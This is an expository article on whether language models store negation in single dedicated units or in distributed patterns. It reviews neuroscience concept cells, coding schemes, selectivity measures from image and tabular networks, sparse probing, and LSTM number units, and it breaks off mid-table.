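# Is Negation Stored in a Few Units or Spread Across Many? Testing Language Models for "Grandmother Cells"

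## What it would mean for a model to have a negation cell

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that fires for one particular person, object or idea and for nothing else. The phrase comes from neuroscience, where writers have mostly used it to contrast with the view that the brain represents a thing by a pattern of activity over many neurons, each of which also helps to represent other things. Large language models are artificial neural networks that predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A concept in such a model might likewise have its own component, or it might exist only as a pattern over components that each do many jobs.

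A negation cell would be a component that carries negation and nothing else. Whether a model has one depends on what counts as a component and what counts as negation. Negation is a useful test case because it is an awkward one. The word "not" is short and frequent, and a single component could plausibly detect it. But its effect on a sentence depends on the phrase it applies to, and models still get this wrong. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

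### From gnostic neurons to concept cells

In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" neurons, single cells high in the brain's processing hierarchy that represent complex things such as a face, a hand or an emotional expression. He placed them in specialised fields of the cortex and predicted that destroying a field would abolish recognition of its category. The popular name came later. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces it to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph or in caricature. The surgeon removes all of them from a patient called Portnoy, who can then no longer remember his mother, and moves on to looking for grandmother cells.

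In Lettvin's joke, the surgeon finds thousands of mother cells. Gross's definition likewise allows many cells to share one response, so that losing one or two does no harm. A concept can therefore have its own dedicated cells and still survive the deletion of any one of them. The surgery removes one concept and leaves related concepts intact, which is much stronger evidence that the cells encode that concept than a list of pictures that made them fire.

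In *Single Units and Sensation*, Horace Barlow (1972) took a position between the extremes. He held that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. He thought a perception corresponds to activity in a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. He called these "cardinal" cells, in contrast to the single "pontifical" cell William James had imagined. As Gross explains, cardinals rank below popes and are more numerous.

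The best-known evidence comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe for clinical reasons. One unit in one patient's hippocampus fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and did not respond significantly to any other picture in the set of 87. A unit in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the letters of her name. Of 993 units (some of them single cells, others the pooled signal of several), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object.

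The discoverers did not conclude that they had found grandmother cells. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different individuals or objects. A half-hour session also covers only a tiny portion of all possible pictures, and the researchers found effective ones so easily that each cell seemed likely to respond to others too. Later analyses tried to estimate how many. *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), a follow-up from the same line of work, rejected the grandmother-cell interpretation. Others have read the evidence differently. The psychologist Bowers defended localist coding in 2009, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, reanalysed the 2005 data and found them compatible with a large population of true grandmother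 cells beside a small population with a distributed code. Recent work uses the term "concept cells". *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026), for example, contrasts these selective neurons with the more distributed representations of the neocortex. After two decades the argument in neuroscience is still open, largely because nobody can show a patient every picture or switch off chosen cells at will, but researchers can do something close to both with a language model.

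### Local, sparse and dense codes

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) classifies codes by the fraction of units that are active when a population represents one item, treating each unit as either active or silent. In a local (or localist) code, each item has its own unit or small group of units, and no unit helps represent more than one item. The keys of a computer keyboard work this way, apart from Shift and Control. In a dense distributed code, about half the units are active for any item, and only the whole pattern identifies it. In a sparse code, each item activates a different small subset of the units, and these subsets may overlap.

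The three codes differ most in capacity. With 100 on/off units, a local code can tell apart 100 items, and a dense code can tell apart 2 to the power 100, or about 10^30. A code with exactly five active units per item can tell apart about 75 million, so allowing a little overlap between items raises capacity far above that of a local code. The other trade-offs in the table below follow the ratings in Földiák (2002), *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*.

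| | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that 100 on/off units can distinguish | 100 | about 75 million (5 active) | about 10^30 |
| Generalisation to similar items | none | good | good |
| Interference between items | none | controlled | strong |
| Tolerance of damage | none | high | very high |
| Items represented at the same time | unlimited | several | one |

The "none" for damage assumes one unit per item. Földiák points out that adding a second copy is an easy remedy. If each copy works 99% of the time and they fail independently, at least one will work 99.99% of the time. The generalisation row is more contentious. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* argues that sparse codes trade some capacity to generalise for their advantages, and that enthusiasm for them goes beyond the evidence.

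For negation, the generalisation row also depends on what the "item" is. A unit that stood for the whole phrase "not gas" would contribute nothing the first time the model processed "not liquid", but a unit that stood only for polarity (whether a clause is affirmed or negated) could work with both phrases. Foldiak and Endres illustrate the general case with a jungle scene in which the right response, running away, depends on a "tiger" component and not on the colour of the leaves. A code that keeps the tiger component separate therefore generalises correctly. The components can have local codes while the scene as a whole has a distributed one.

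Földiák also distinguishes two easily confused measurements. In a grid with a row for every input and a column for every unit, counting the active units along a row gives the sparseness of the code for that input. Counting down a column gives the selectivity of that unit, or how exclusively it responds to one thing. For on/off units, the two averages over the whole grid must be equal, but you can't infer much about one unit's selectivity from the sparseness of the code for one input. A researcher who finds only a few units active on "not" has measured sparseness. Calling one of those units a negation cell also requires measuring its selectivity over a wide range of text that has nothing to do with negation.

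### Which parts of a transformer can count as units

In a brain the neuron is the obvious unit. A language model offers several candidates, and experimenters have used them all.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token, and each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention block and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP. Zhou and colleagues write the final vector of a model with L layers as a plain sum,

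$$h_{L+1} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i),$$

where E is the embedding and A and M are the attention and MLP outputs of layer i. The model multiplies this final vector, after a normalisation step, by a matrix that yields a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the prediction. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one addition contributed to the score of a given word.

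An attention block contains several attention heads. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. Only heads move information between tokens, so they are natural candidates for linking "not" to a later word. But a head is a larger unit than a neuron. In GPT-2 Small, which has a residual stream of 768 numbers and 12 heads in each layer, each head's output varies along 64 dimensions. Negation could be a faint pattern within those 64 dimensions, alongside much other information, so the claim that one head carries negation is far weaker than the same claim about one neuron.

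A neuron, in a transformer, is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside an MLP. In the simplest design, neuron j computes

$$a_j = \phi(r_j \cdot h + b_j)$$

from the incoming vector h, and then adds $a_j w_j$ to the stream. Here r is the pattern the neuron reads, w is the pattern it writes, b is a constant and φ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. (Many newer models multiply two such readings together, but each neuron still has one activation and one output pattern.) A neuron thus has two ends, and it can be selective in what it reads without having any clean effect through what it writes. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, found some neurons that erase information already in the stream and others that preserve it. An erasing neuron is at least the kind of thing that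 could remove a negated concept, though the twelve linguistic concepts on which Kearney scored model components do not include negation.

The last candidate is a direction, which is a fixed vector v in the space of activations. The dot product of v with an activation measures how far the activation extends along v, and that number can represent the strength of a concept. A single neuron is the special case in which v points along one axis of the MLP's hidden layer.

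### How a change of axes alters the answer

Suppose that a layer has 1,000 neurons and that its negation direction puts equal weight on every one of them. As a vector of length 1, the direction has the same component c everywhere, with

$$1000\,c^2 = 1, \qquad c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}} \approx 0.032.$$

Deleting one neuron sets one component of the vector to zero, which removes c², or 0.1%, of its squared length. If an activation extends a distance a along the direction, a later part of the model that reads this distance will get 0.999a. Deleting any 100 neurons still leaves 0.9a. An experimenter who disables neurons one at a time will find no noticeable effect and will reasonably report that negation is distributed.

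We can also describe the same layer with a different set of 1,000 perpendicular axes, the first of which points along the negation direction. That direction then becomes (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The change preserves all lengths, angles and information, but deleting the first coordinate now removes 100% of the signal, so an experimenter using these coordinates would find a perfect negation cell.

The choice of axes in the residual stream is mostly arbitrary. Once the fixed scale factors in the normalisation steps are folded into the matrices that read from the stream or write to it, one can rotate the stream and counter-rotate those matrices, and the model computes exactly the same function. Inside an MLP the axes do matter, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), a ReLU turns them into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same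 point has coordinates (0, 1.41), and a ReLU applied there would leave it unchanged. Because the result depends on the axes, researchers call the neuron axes a privileged basis.

Kearney tested this theoretical argument in GPT-2 medium by comparing how well directions from several places in the network represented basic linguistic concepts, such as whether a token is a plural noun or a past-tense verb. The neurons in the first layer of the MLPs represented the concepts best. This is a good reason to look at neurons, but it does not show that any neuron is used for only one concept, since a neuron can separate plural nouns from other tokens quite well and still have other uses.

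Foldiak and Endres noticed a general problem with measures of sparseness, which is that an invertible linear transformation can greatly change the measured value without changing what a linear readout can recover. They suggest that one might define the sparseness of a code as the highest value any such transformation can achieve. By that standard, the evenly spread negation direction would count as local, and so would any other directions in the layer that are perpendicular to it and to one another, up to a total of one per neuron. Finding a negation direction therefore doesn't show whether there is a negation neuron.

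### More concepts than neurons

Rotation can give every concept its own axis only if there are no more concepts than dimensions, and a language model presumably needs many more. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store the extra concepts as overlapping directions that are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces have room for many such directions. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap (cosine) of about 0.032.

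Superposition causes interference between concepts. Suppose that negation has strength 1 in some activation and that ten other concepts with random directions are also present at strength 1. Reading the negation direction then returns 1 plus an error of typically √10 × 0.032, or about 0.1, which is tolerable. With a thousand other concepts present, the typical error is about 1, as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is another form of the sparse code in the table. It also means that a typical neuron helps represent many unrelated concepts, which is called polysemanticity. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that features, by which they mean meaningful and interpretable representations, do not match up neatly with a network's units.

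No rotation can pull overlapping directions apart, so researchers learn a larger set of directions instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that approximates an activation x as a sum of entries from a learned dictionary,

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{D} \alpha_i(x)\, f_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is a fixed direction, usually called a feature or latent. The coefficient $\alpha_i(x)$ is how much of that direction the current activation contains, and D usually exceeds the number of dimensions of x. In the simplest design, a single linear layer followed by a ReLU computes the coefficients. Training adjusts this layer's weights and the dictionary to make the squared reconstruction error small. A penalty on the size of the coefficients, or a hard limit on how many can be nonzero, keeps most of them at zero. This leaves an experimenter with fewer active units to examine. According to Zhou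 and colleagues, the MLPs of modern models typically have more than 10,000 neurons per layer, and an SAE can reduce what is active on a given input to fewer than 100 latents.

A feature that is active on negated text and inactive elsewhere would be a negation cell in the dictionary, though its direction might still have small weights on thousands of neurons. Negation would then be both localist in features and distributed in neurons. I would treat the localist finding with some caution, because training penalizes having many active entries, which tends to make the description look localist whatever the network does. The sum is also only an approximation and always leaves out some part of x.

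### Four things that "encoding negation" can mean

What counts as a negation cell depends on the meaning of "negation" as well as the choice of unit. The word covers at least four functions, and a component could perform one without contributing to the others.

The simplest task for a negation cell is to detect the cue, which is the word or affix that negates, such as "not", "never", "no" or "un-". English has few of these, so one unit, or one unit per cue, could be enough. Affixes are harder to detect because "un" also begins "uncle" and "under", but a detector for "not" needs little more than the identity of the token.

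A cue detector does not identify which phrase the cue negates. "The man who is not tall is rich" and "The man who is tall is not rich" contain the same words, but the model has to mark "tall" as negated in the first and "rich" in the second. This requires moving information between tokens, which only attention can do. Zhou and colleagues report that in the two models they studied most closely, attention carries a representation of "not" to the position of the negated phrase. The mark itself could be a single direction that means "negated" wherever it appears, even if many heads help to put it there.

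The model must then change the phrase's meaning, and it can't do this just by adding a fixed vector. Suppose the model marks every negated phrase by adding the same vector n to the stream, and let u be the vector that reads off the score of the answer "solid". If nothing further happens, and leaving normalisation aside, adding n changes that score by u · n, whatever the phrase was. But negating "gas" should raise the score of "solid" and negating "solid" should lower it, and no choice of n does both. Later nonlinear components must therefore combine the mark with the phrase it marks. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that "not" can apply to any concept, so the word alone gives no information about which answer is right. They consider two ways a model could combine "not" with a concept: suppressing words related to the concept, or constructing a new representation of the whole negative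 phrase. In the terms that He and colleagues borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, these are different algorithms, and whether negation is local or distributed is a separate question about implementation, because either algorithm could run on a few units or on thousands.

The last job is to represent the result. For a state of matter, "not gas" means solid or liquid, so the model needs an activation that promotes those words. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) divides this job into keeping the category of the answer and shifting the preference among candidates. For example, a negated question about an animal still calls for an animal, but a different one.

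There is reason to expect a model to use different codes for different parts of negation. Collins and Jin observe that a local code can cover all the possibilities only when they vary along very few dimensions, as colours do. Polarity has only two values, so a local code for it needs very few units, but the phrases that can follow "not" are practically endless, and a model with a private unit for each negated meaning would quickly run out. Collins and Jin also argue that even a grandmother-cell system needs a distributed code for its input. They do not apply this argument to negation, but if it carries over, a localist cue detector or polarity mark could coexist with a distributed representation of "not gas". Whether trained models work like this has to be tested, since nothing in training forces a network to use the most efficient code.

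### Three questions for any experiment

Three questions therefore need answers before an experiment on negation in a language model can be evidence for or against a negation cell.

1. Which unit did the researchers test: a neuron, an attention head, a direction or an SAE feature?
2. Which job did they test: detecting the cue, marking the phrase, changing the meaning or representing the result?
3. What kind of evidence did they collect?

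Recording a unit's activity, or training a small classifier (a probe) to read negation off the activations, shows at most that the activations contain information about negation. As Kearney notes, a probe may recover a token's part of speech from late layers that no longer use it. Ablation disables a unit, for example by setting its output to zero, and tests whether behaviour suffers. If it doesn't, the result is hard to interpret, because the model could have spare copies of the unit or could spread negation evenly across many units. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its counterpart from a matched run, such as the same sentence without "not", and measures the change in the output. Steering adds or subtracts a direction in the activations while the model runs, to test whether that direction is enough to flip the polarity of an answer. To establish a negation cell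 in the strict sense, researchers would also have to show that removing it leaves everything else intact.

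## Does a unit respond only to one concept? Lessons from image networks

A negation cell would have to be active on negation and quiet on everything else. Researchers developed most of the tests for this kind of selectivity on image classifiers, networks that sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. They disagreed about whether such networks contain "object detectors", partly because different measures gave the same units very different scores. Anyone looking for a negation neuron has to choose among the same measures. These measures use only recordings of activity, so testing whether the network relies on a unit requires ablation or patching.

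### The claim that image networks contain object detectors

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across an image. They trained it to recognise scenes and never taught it about objects, but some of its hidden units seemed to respond to particular objects anyway. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and asked people what the critical parts of those images showed. The unit's precision is the share that belongs to one concept:

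$$P_n = \frac{\text{images of the concept among the } n \text{ strongest activations}}{n}.$$

They called a unit an object detector if its precision exceeded 0.75. One unit scored 0.84 for lamps.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared averages instead. If μ_A is a unit's mean activation on the class that excites it most and μ_B is its mean on all other inputs, then its class-conditional mean selectivity is

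$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\mu_A + \mu_B}.$$

For activations that are never negative, this score is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when the unit is inactive outside the class. Morcos and colleagues warned that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. They also found that high-scoring units were not especially important to the network's performance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that networks can do without class-selective units.

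Bowers, who had defended localist coding in the brain, and his colleagues used a much stricter standard. A unit is localist for a concept if its weakest response to the concept is stronger than its strongest response to anything else:

$$\min_{x \in A} a(x) > \max_{x \notin A} a(x).$$

In 2014 they reported units that met this standard for single letters or words in small recurrent networks that modelled human short-term memory. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time.

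### How far the measures disagreed

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), Gale, Martin, Bowers and colleagues applied all these measures to the same units. They worked mainly on AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded from 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

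None of these units was localist, but in the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a mean selectivity above 0.9, and 14 had a precision above 0.9. The table shows six units from the three layers, with precision calculated over the top 100 activations.

| Unit | Mean selectivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
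| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Across all units, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.38. The mean-based score often failed to single out one class. In the last hidden layer, units averaged 0.848 for their best class and 0.831 for their second-best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, although orangutans were the most common class among its strongest activations. Gale and colleagues attribute much of the problem to zero activations. Most images don't activate a typical unit, so the mean over all other classes is tiny, and almost any class with a few strong responses gets a high score.

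Unit fc6.1199 illustrates a different weakness of precision. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, so it easily qualifies as a Monarch detector on the 2014 criterion. But the data contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so the test covered only 5% of them. The unit's activation was exactly zero for another 72 Monarch photographs.

To capture both kinds of error, Gale and colleagues turned to signal detection theory. For any threshold t, recall is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit above t, and specificity is the share of all other images that stay below it. Maximum informedness is

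$$\max_t\,[\text{recall}(t) + \text{specificity}(t) - 1],$$

which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one. The best unit, again for Monarchs, scored 0.91. The paper reports that over 99% of the images above this unit's best threshold were nevertheless not Monarchs. Its other figures imply slightly less. A score of 0.91 means that at most 9% of other images can exceed the threshold, or about 65,000, against at most 1,241 Monarchs, so the share of wrong images is at most about 98%.

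Either way the number looks bad for the unit, but it also depends on how rare Monarchs were in the test, where they made up 0.17% of the images. If half of the images had been Monarchs, at least 92% of those above the same threshold would have been correct. I think Gale and colleagues were right to reject the label "object detector", since no one could tell from this unit alone that a Monarch was present. But the overlap between its responses to Monarchs and to other things is better evidence that the unit is not a grandmother cell. On their measure of overlap, at least one non-Monarch image activated the best unit in AlexNet more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. That test is also harsh, because a single odd or mislabelled photograph among 700,000 can make a unit fail.

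The group also checked units that others had labelled as bus detectors in two newer networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The labels came from a method that compares where in an image a unit is active with where the object is. On average, bus images activated these units more than other images did, but for every unit, at least 40 of the 100 images that activated it most showed something else. One of the best units, in VGG-16, responded to 99% of bus images and, at least weakly, to 49% of the rest.

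Localist units appeared in the recurrent networks but not in the image networks. Bowers's explanation is that a memory network must keep several words active at once, and overlapping distributed patterns would blend into an ambiguous mixture. An image classifier handles one picture at a time, so it avoids this problem. Gale and colleagues concede that the recurrent networks were also far smaller, which could explain the difference by itself. It isn't clear which case a language model resembles. It has to keep track of many words, but it has a separate residual stream at each token position, which should reduce the need to give each word its own unit.

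### A supposed negation neuron

Suppose we test whether an MLP neuron marks negated phrases, and find that it fires on 90% of negated tokens (words inside the scope of a negation) and on 5% of all other tokens. When the neuron fires, how often is the token negated?

That depends on how common negation is. If 10% of tokens are negated, then out of 1,000 tokens the neuron fires on 90 of the 100 negated tokens and 45 of the 900 others, so 67% of its firings are correct. If 2% are negated, it fires on 18 of the 20 negated tokens and 49 of the 980 others, so only 27% are correct. At any base rate, a firing multiplies the odds that a token is negated by 0.90/0.05, or 18, so odds of 1 to 9 become 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 49 become about 1 to 2.7.

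The neuron is the same in both cases. Gale and colleagues suggest that one might reasonably call a unit a detector if it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. By that standard, this neuron is a negation detector only in text where more than about 5.3% of tokens are negated. Experimenters often use matched pairs of sentences, one affirmative and one negated. If half of the tokens they measure are negated, 95% of the neuron's firings will be correct. A reader who sees only that figure will think the neuron is far more selective in ordinary text than it is.

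A measure based on means hides the problem altogether. If the neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, its mean selectivity is

$$\frac{0.90 - 0.05}{0.90 + 0.05} \approx 0.89,$$

whether negation is common or rare. A neuron that fired on "cannot" and on nothing else would score a perfect 1, even though it missed every other cue.

Scores from different papers aren't always comparable either. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies a similar index to the image models in CLIP, but compares the highest class mean with the average of all the class means. With two classes, negated and not negated, the same neuron would score 0.31 on this index, and no neuron with non-negative activations could score above 0.33. An experimenter should therefore report recall and the rate of false firings, so that readers can work out the precision for a given kind of text.

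### Sparse probing in language models

The image studies mostly scored units one at a time. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, asked instead how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept in a language model. They trained a probe that could read at most k neurons of a layer. It predicts that the concept is present when

$$b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i > 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

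where S is the chosen set of neurons, the a's are their activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The experimenter then lowers k, for example from 256 to 1, and plots the probe's performance against k.

Plain accuracy is a poor choice for that plot when the concept is rare. If 2% of tokens are negated, the neuron in the example above classifies 95% of tokens correctly, but a probe that always answered "not negated" would get 98%. Gurnee and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

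$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The example neuron's F1 is 0.41 when 2% of tokens are negated and 0.92 when half are, so F1 also depends on how common negation is in the data.

A high score at k = 1 identifies a candidate for a dedicated neuron. If the score is low at k = 1 and climbs as k grows, there are at least two explanations. The concept may be in superposition, or it may be a union of narrower concepts, each with its own neuron. Negation could easily be such a union, with one neuron for "not", another for "never" and another for "un-". Gurnee and colleagues point out that checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two. In a union, each instance activates only the neuron for its own type, whereas in superposition several fire at once. The check doesn't help with a concept that combines others, such as "living female soccer player", because all the component neurons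 are active together.

They applied the method to more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. None of the feature collections they describe was for negation, but their results include good examples of both kinds of code. In early layers, they looked for neurons that respond to a two-word phrase such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding together the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed, which is how superposition can work despite the interference. A negation neuron found with matched sentence pairs would also need to be checked on ordinary text.

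In middle layers they found neurons that seemed to have a single use. One was active on French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. But the French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and they considered it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron has only one use. For example, a neuron for titles of research papers had an F1 score above 0.95 on the test data, but when they counted all its activations, paper titles accounted for less than half. Most of the rest were section titles, which were so rare among the random negative examples that the errors barely affected the score.

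Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but some features were spread across more. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. If negation splits in the same way, a larger model could score worse at k = 1 even though every neuron involved was more specialised.

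### The 2026 search in models of tabular data

Knauer and Rodner (*In Search of Grandmother Cells*, 2026) have since extended the search to TabPFN, a general-purpose transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it records from hospital emergency departments and looked for neurons tied to particular diagnostic codes.

Their measure begins with the mutual information between a neuron's activations and a concept, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They rank all N neurons by this quantity. If p is the fraction of neurons that do at least as well as neuron i on concept j, the pair's surprisal is s_ij = −log p. Selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total surprisal over all C concepts:

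$$\text{selectivity}_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_{ic}}.$$

The highest selectivity was 0.73, for a neuron in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations. Knauer and Rodner picked the best pair of neuron and code for each of four prediction tasks, and two of the four pairs were statistically significant. They describe the selectivity as moderate and say they did not find grandmother cells.

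The 0.73 neuron's rank supports that caution. Its surprisal of 6.13 corresponds to fifth place among the model's 2,304 neurons, so four others carried at least as much information about congenital malformations. The measure also covers only the concepts on the experimenter's list, and a shorter list tends to produce higher scores. If the list contained only "negated" and "plural", a neuron equally tied to both would score 0.5. The study's neurons are the 192 coordinates of each layer's output, not coordinates of an MLP's hidden layer, so the earlier worry about arbitrary axes applies. A direction that doesn't line up with any single coordinate might be more selective.

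### The stimulus that nobody tried

Every measure so far covers only the inputs the experimenter used. A unit may look selective because the experimenter didn't test other inputs that activate it. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Jennifer Aniston neuron of Quian Quiroga and colleagues later turned out to also respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

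Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how many other things such a cell might respond to. They used recordings from 1,425 units in 11 patients and treated each unit as either responding to a picture or not. For a single cell that responds to s of S pictures, the probability that its true response rate is a is proportional to

$$a^s (1-a)^{S-s},$$

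if all rates were equally likely beforehand. Extending this to whole recording sessions gave an average rate of about 0.54%. A typical adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 objects, so each cell would respond to some 50 to 150 of them. People sometimes quote this range as if it described the Aniston neuron itself, but it is an estimate for a typical cell in that part of the brain. Waydo and colleagues also considered it an upper bound, partly because electrodes miss the many cells that stay silent and partly because the pictures showed things the patients knew well.

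By the same formula, the 87 pictures used to test the Aniston neuron establish little about how selective it is. If a cell stays silent on 80 pictures of other things, one can be 95% confident only that it responds to fewer than 3.6% of other things. For someone who recognises 10,000 objects, that could still be about 360 objects. The true limit is higher, because many of the pictures were different views of the same few people and places.

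*The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* offers a partial defense of localist codes by arguing that a few varied stimuli are enough to rule out a dense code. A cell that responded to half of all things would stay silent on 80 in a row about once in 10^24 attempts. However, this argument doesn't rule out the main alternative, a sparse distributed code, which also predicts such silence.

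Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, replied with networks small enough to test on every input. Each input was a string of 500 bits belonging to one of ten classes. Each class had a block of 50 positions that were always 1 for its members, and the other bits were random. After training, they checked every hidden neuron against the whole data set and counted it as a local code if a clear gap separated its activations for one class from those for all the others. They also counted neurons that switched off for one class. Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons qualified.

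So networks can learn strictly localist neurons without anyone building them in. The researchers tested every input in the generated data set, so no untested training example could overturn the finding, but they did not test all 2^500 possible strings. Gale, Martin and Bowers accept that experimenters must decide what range of inputs is reasonable. The design also favoured local codes by giving every class a block of shared bits. When the researchers randomly deleted about 40% of that block, the local codes disappeared. Dropout, which here switched off a random 90% of hidden neurons during training, raised the average number of local codes from 18 to 74, whereas giving each class its own output unit drastically reduced it. A negation cue is the kind of shared feature that encouraged local codes here, unlike the meaning of a negated phrase.

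No one can test a language model on every text, but this objection is weaker for a model than for a brain. If a neuron never fires on a million random affirmative tokens, it probably fires on fewer than three in a million, which would hardly affect its precision. Random samples can still miss rare but systematic exceptions, as the title neuron showed. Gurnee and colleagues note that, because of how Pythia models are built, neurons in the first layer depend only on the current token, so an experimenter could run the entire vocabulary through one and list every token that activates it. This could settle whether the neuron detects a one-token cue such as "not", but the neuron could not mark which later words the cue negates, because its activation depends on the current token alone.

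### Controls for a negation neuron

Most tests must use a sample, so how much a high score means depends on the choice of negative examples, those without the concept. Gurnee and colleagues describe a search for a "politician" neuron. If the other names in the data belong to people outside politics, a high-scoring neuron might respond to anything political. If the comparison is with random words, it might respond to any person. For negation, the likely alternative explanations are that the neuron responds to the word "not", to unpleasant statements, or to position in the sentence. The controls in the table test for these and a few others.

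| Control | Test material | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Varied cues | "never", "cannot", "nobody", "unhappy", with "unite" as a decoy | The unit detects one word or spelling |
| Non-negating "not" | "It is not only cheap but fast"; "whether or not it rains" | The unit responds to "not" whatever it does |
| Scope | "The bus that is not red is late", measured at "red" and at "late" | The unit stays on after any cue |
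| Double negation | "It is not impossible" | The unit registers cues, not the polarity of the claim |
| Sentiment | "good", "not good", "bad", "not bad" in the same sentence | The unit responds to unpleasant content |
| Length | "The door is not open" against "The door is now open" | The unit responds to an extra word or a shift in position |

The correct response to "not impossible" depends on what the unit is being tested for. A unit that detects negation cues should respond to both "not" and "im-". A unit that tracks the polarity of the whole claim should end up near its affirmative level, though perhaps not at it, since "not impossible" is weaker than "possible". The model may also read a word like "unhappy" as one token or several, so the experimenter has to check where the word's negation could first appear.

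Word order also matters, because the language models discussed here read from left to right. At "not" in "not only cheap", the model has not yet processed "only", so no unit's activation can reflect the fact that the phrase will affirm cheapness. The measurement has to come later, at "cheap". In "whether or not", "whether" comes first, so a measurement at "not" is fair. A test of scope should use words that follow the cue but lie outside its reach, like "late" in the table, because a word before the cue will always look unaffected.

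A test that uses sentiment has to include "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". A unit for unpleasant content should be active on "bad" and "not good", while a unit for negation should be active on "not good" and "not bad". If most of the negated sentences in a data set are complaints, researchers can't use it to tell the two kinds of unit apart.

Finally, the experimenter should report the results for each control separately. If one use of "not" in fifty is "not only", a unit that gets every "not only" wrong can still be right on 98% of the pooled examples.

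## Does the model use the unit? Lessons from grammar units

Recording a unit's activity doesn't show whether the model uses the unit. The clearest evidence that a language model can depend on single units comes from grammatical number, not negation. After "The boys near the car", a model should give "greet" a higher probability than "greets", even though the nearest noun is singular. To do this, some part of the network has to retain the information that "boys" is plural after the model processes "car".

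### Two units that carry singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for that part in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia. It has two layers of 650 units. Each unit has a memory cell C, which the network updates at every word t:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{C}_t.$$

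The forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1. The cell keeps its old value when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and replaces it with the new candidate value C̃ when f is near 0 and i is near 1. A unit can therefore store a subject's number if its input gate opens at the subject and then stays shut until the verb.

The researchers set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and counted how often the network still preferred the correct verb form. Guessing would score 50%. Two units, 776 and 988, stood out. In the table, a dash means accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

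| Start of sentence | Intact | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys … | 100 | – | – |
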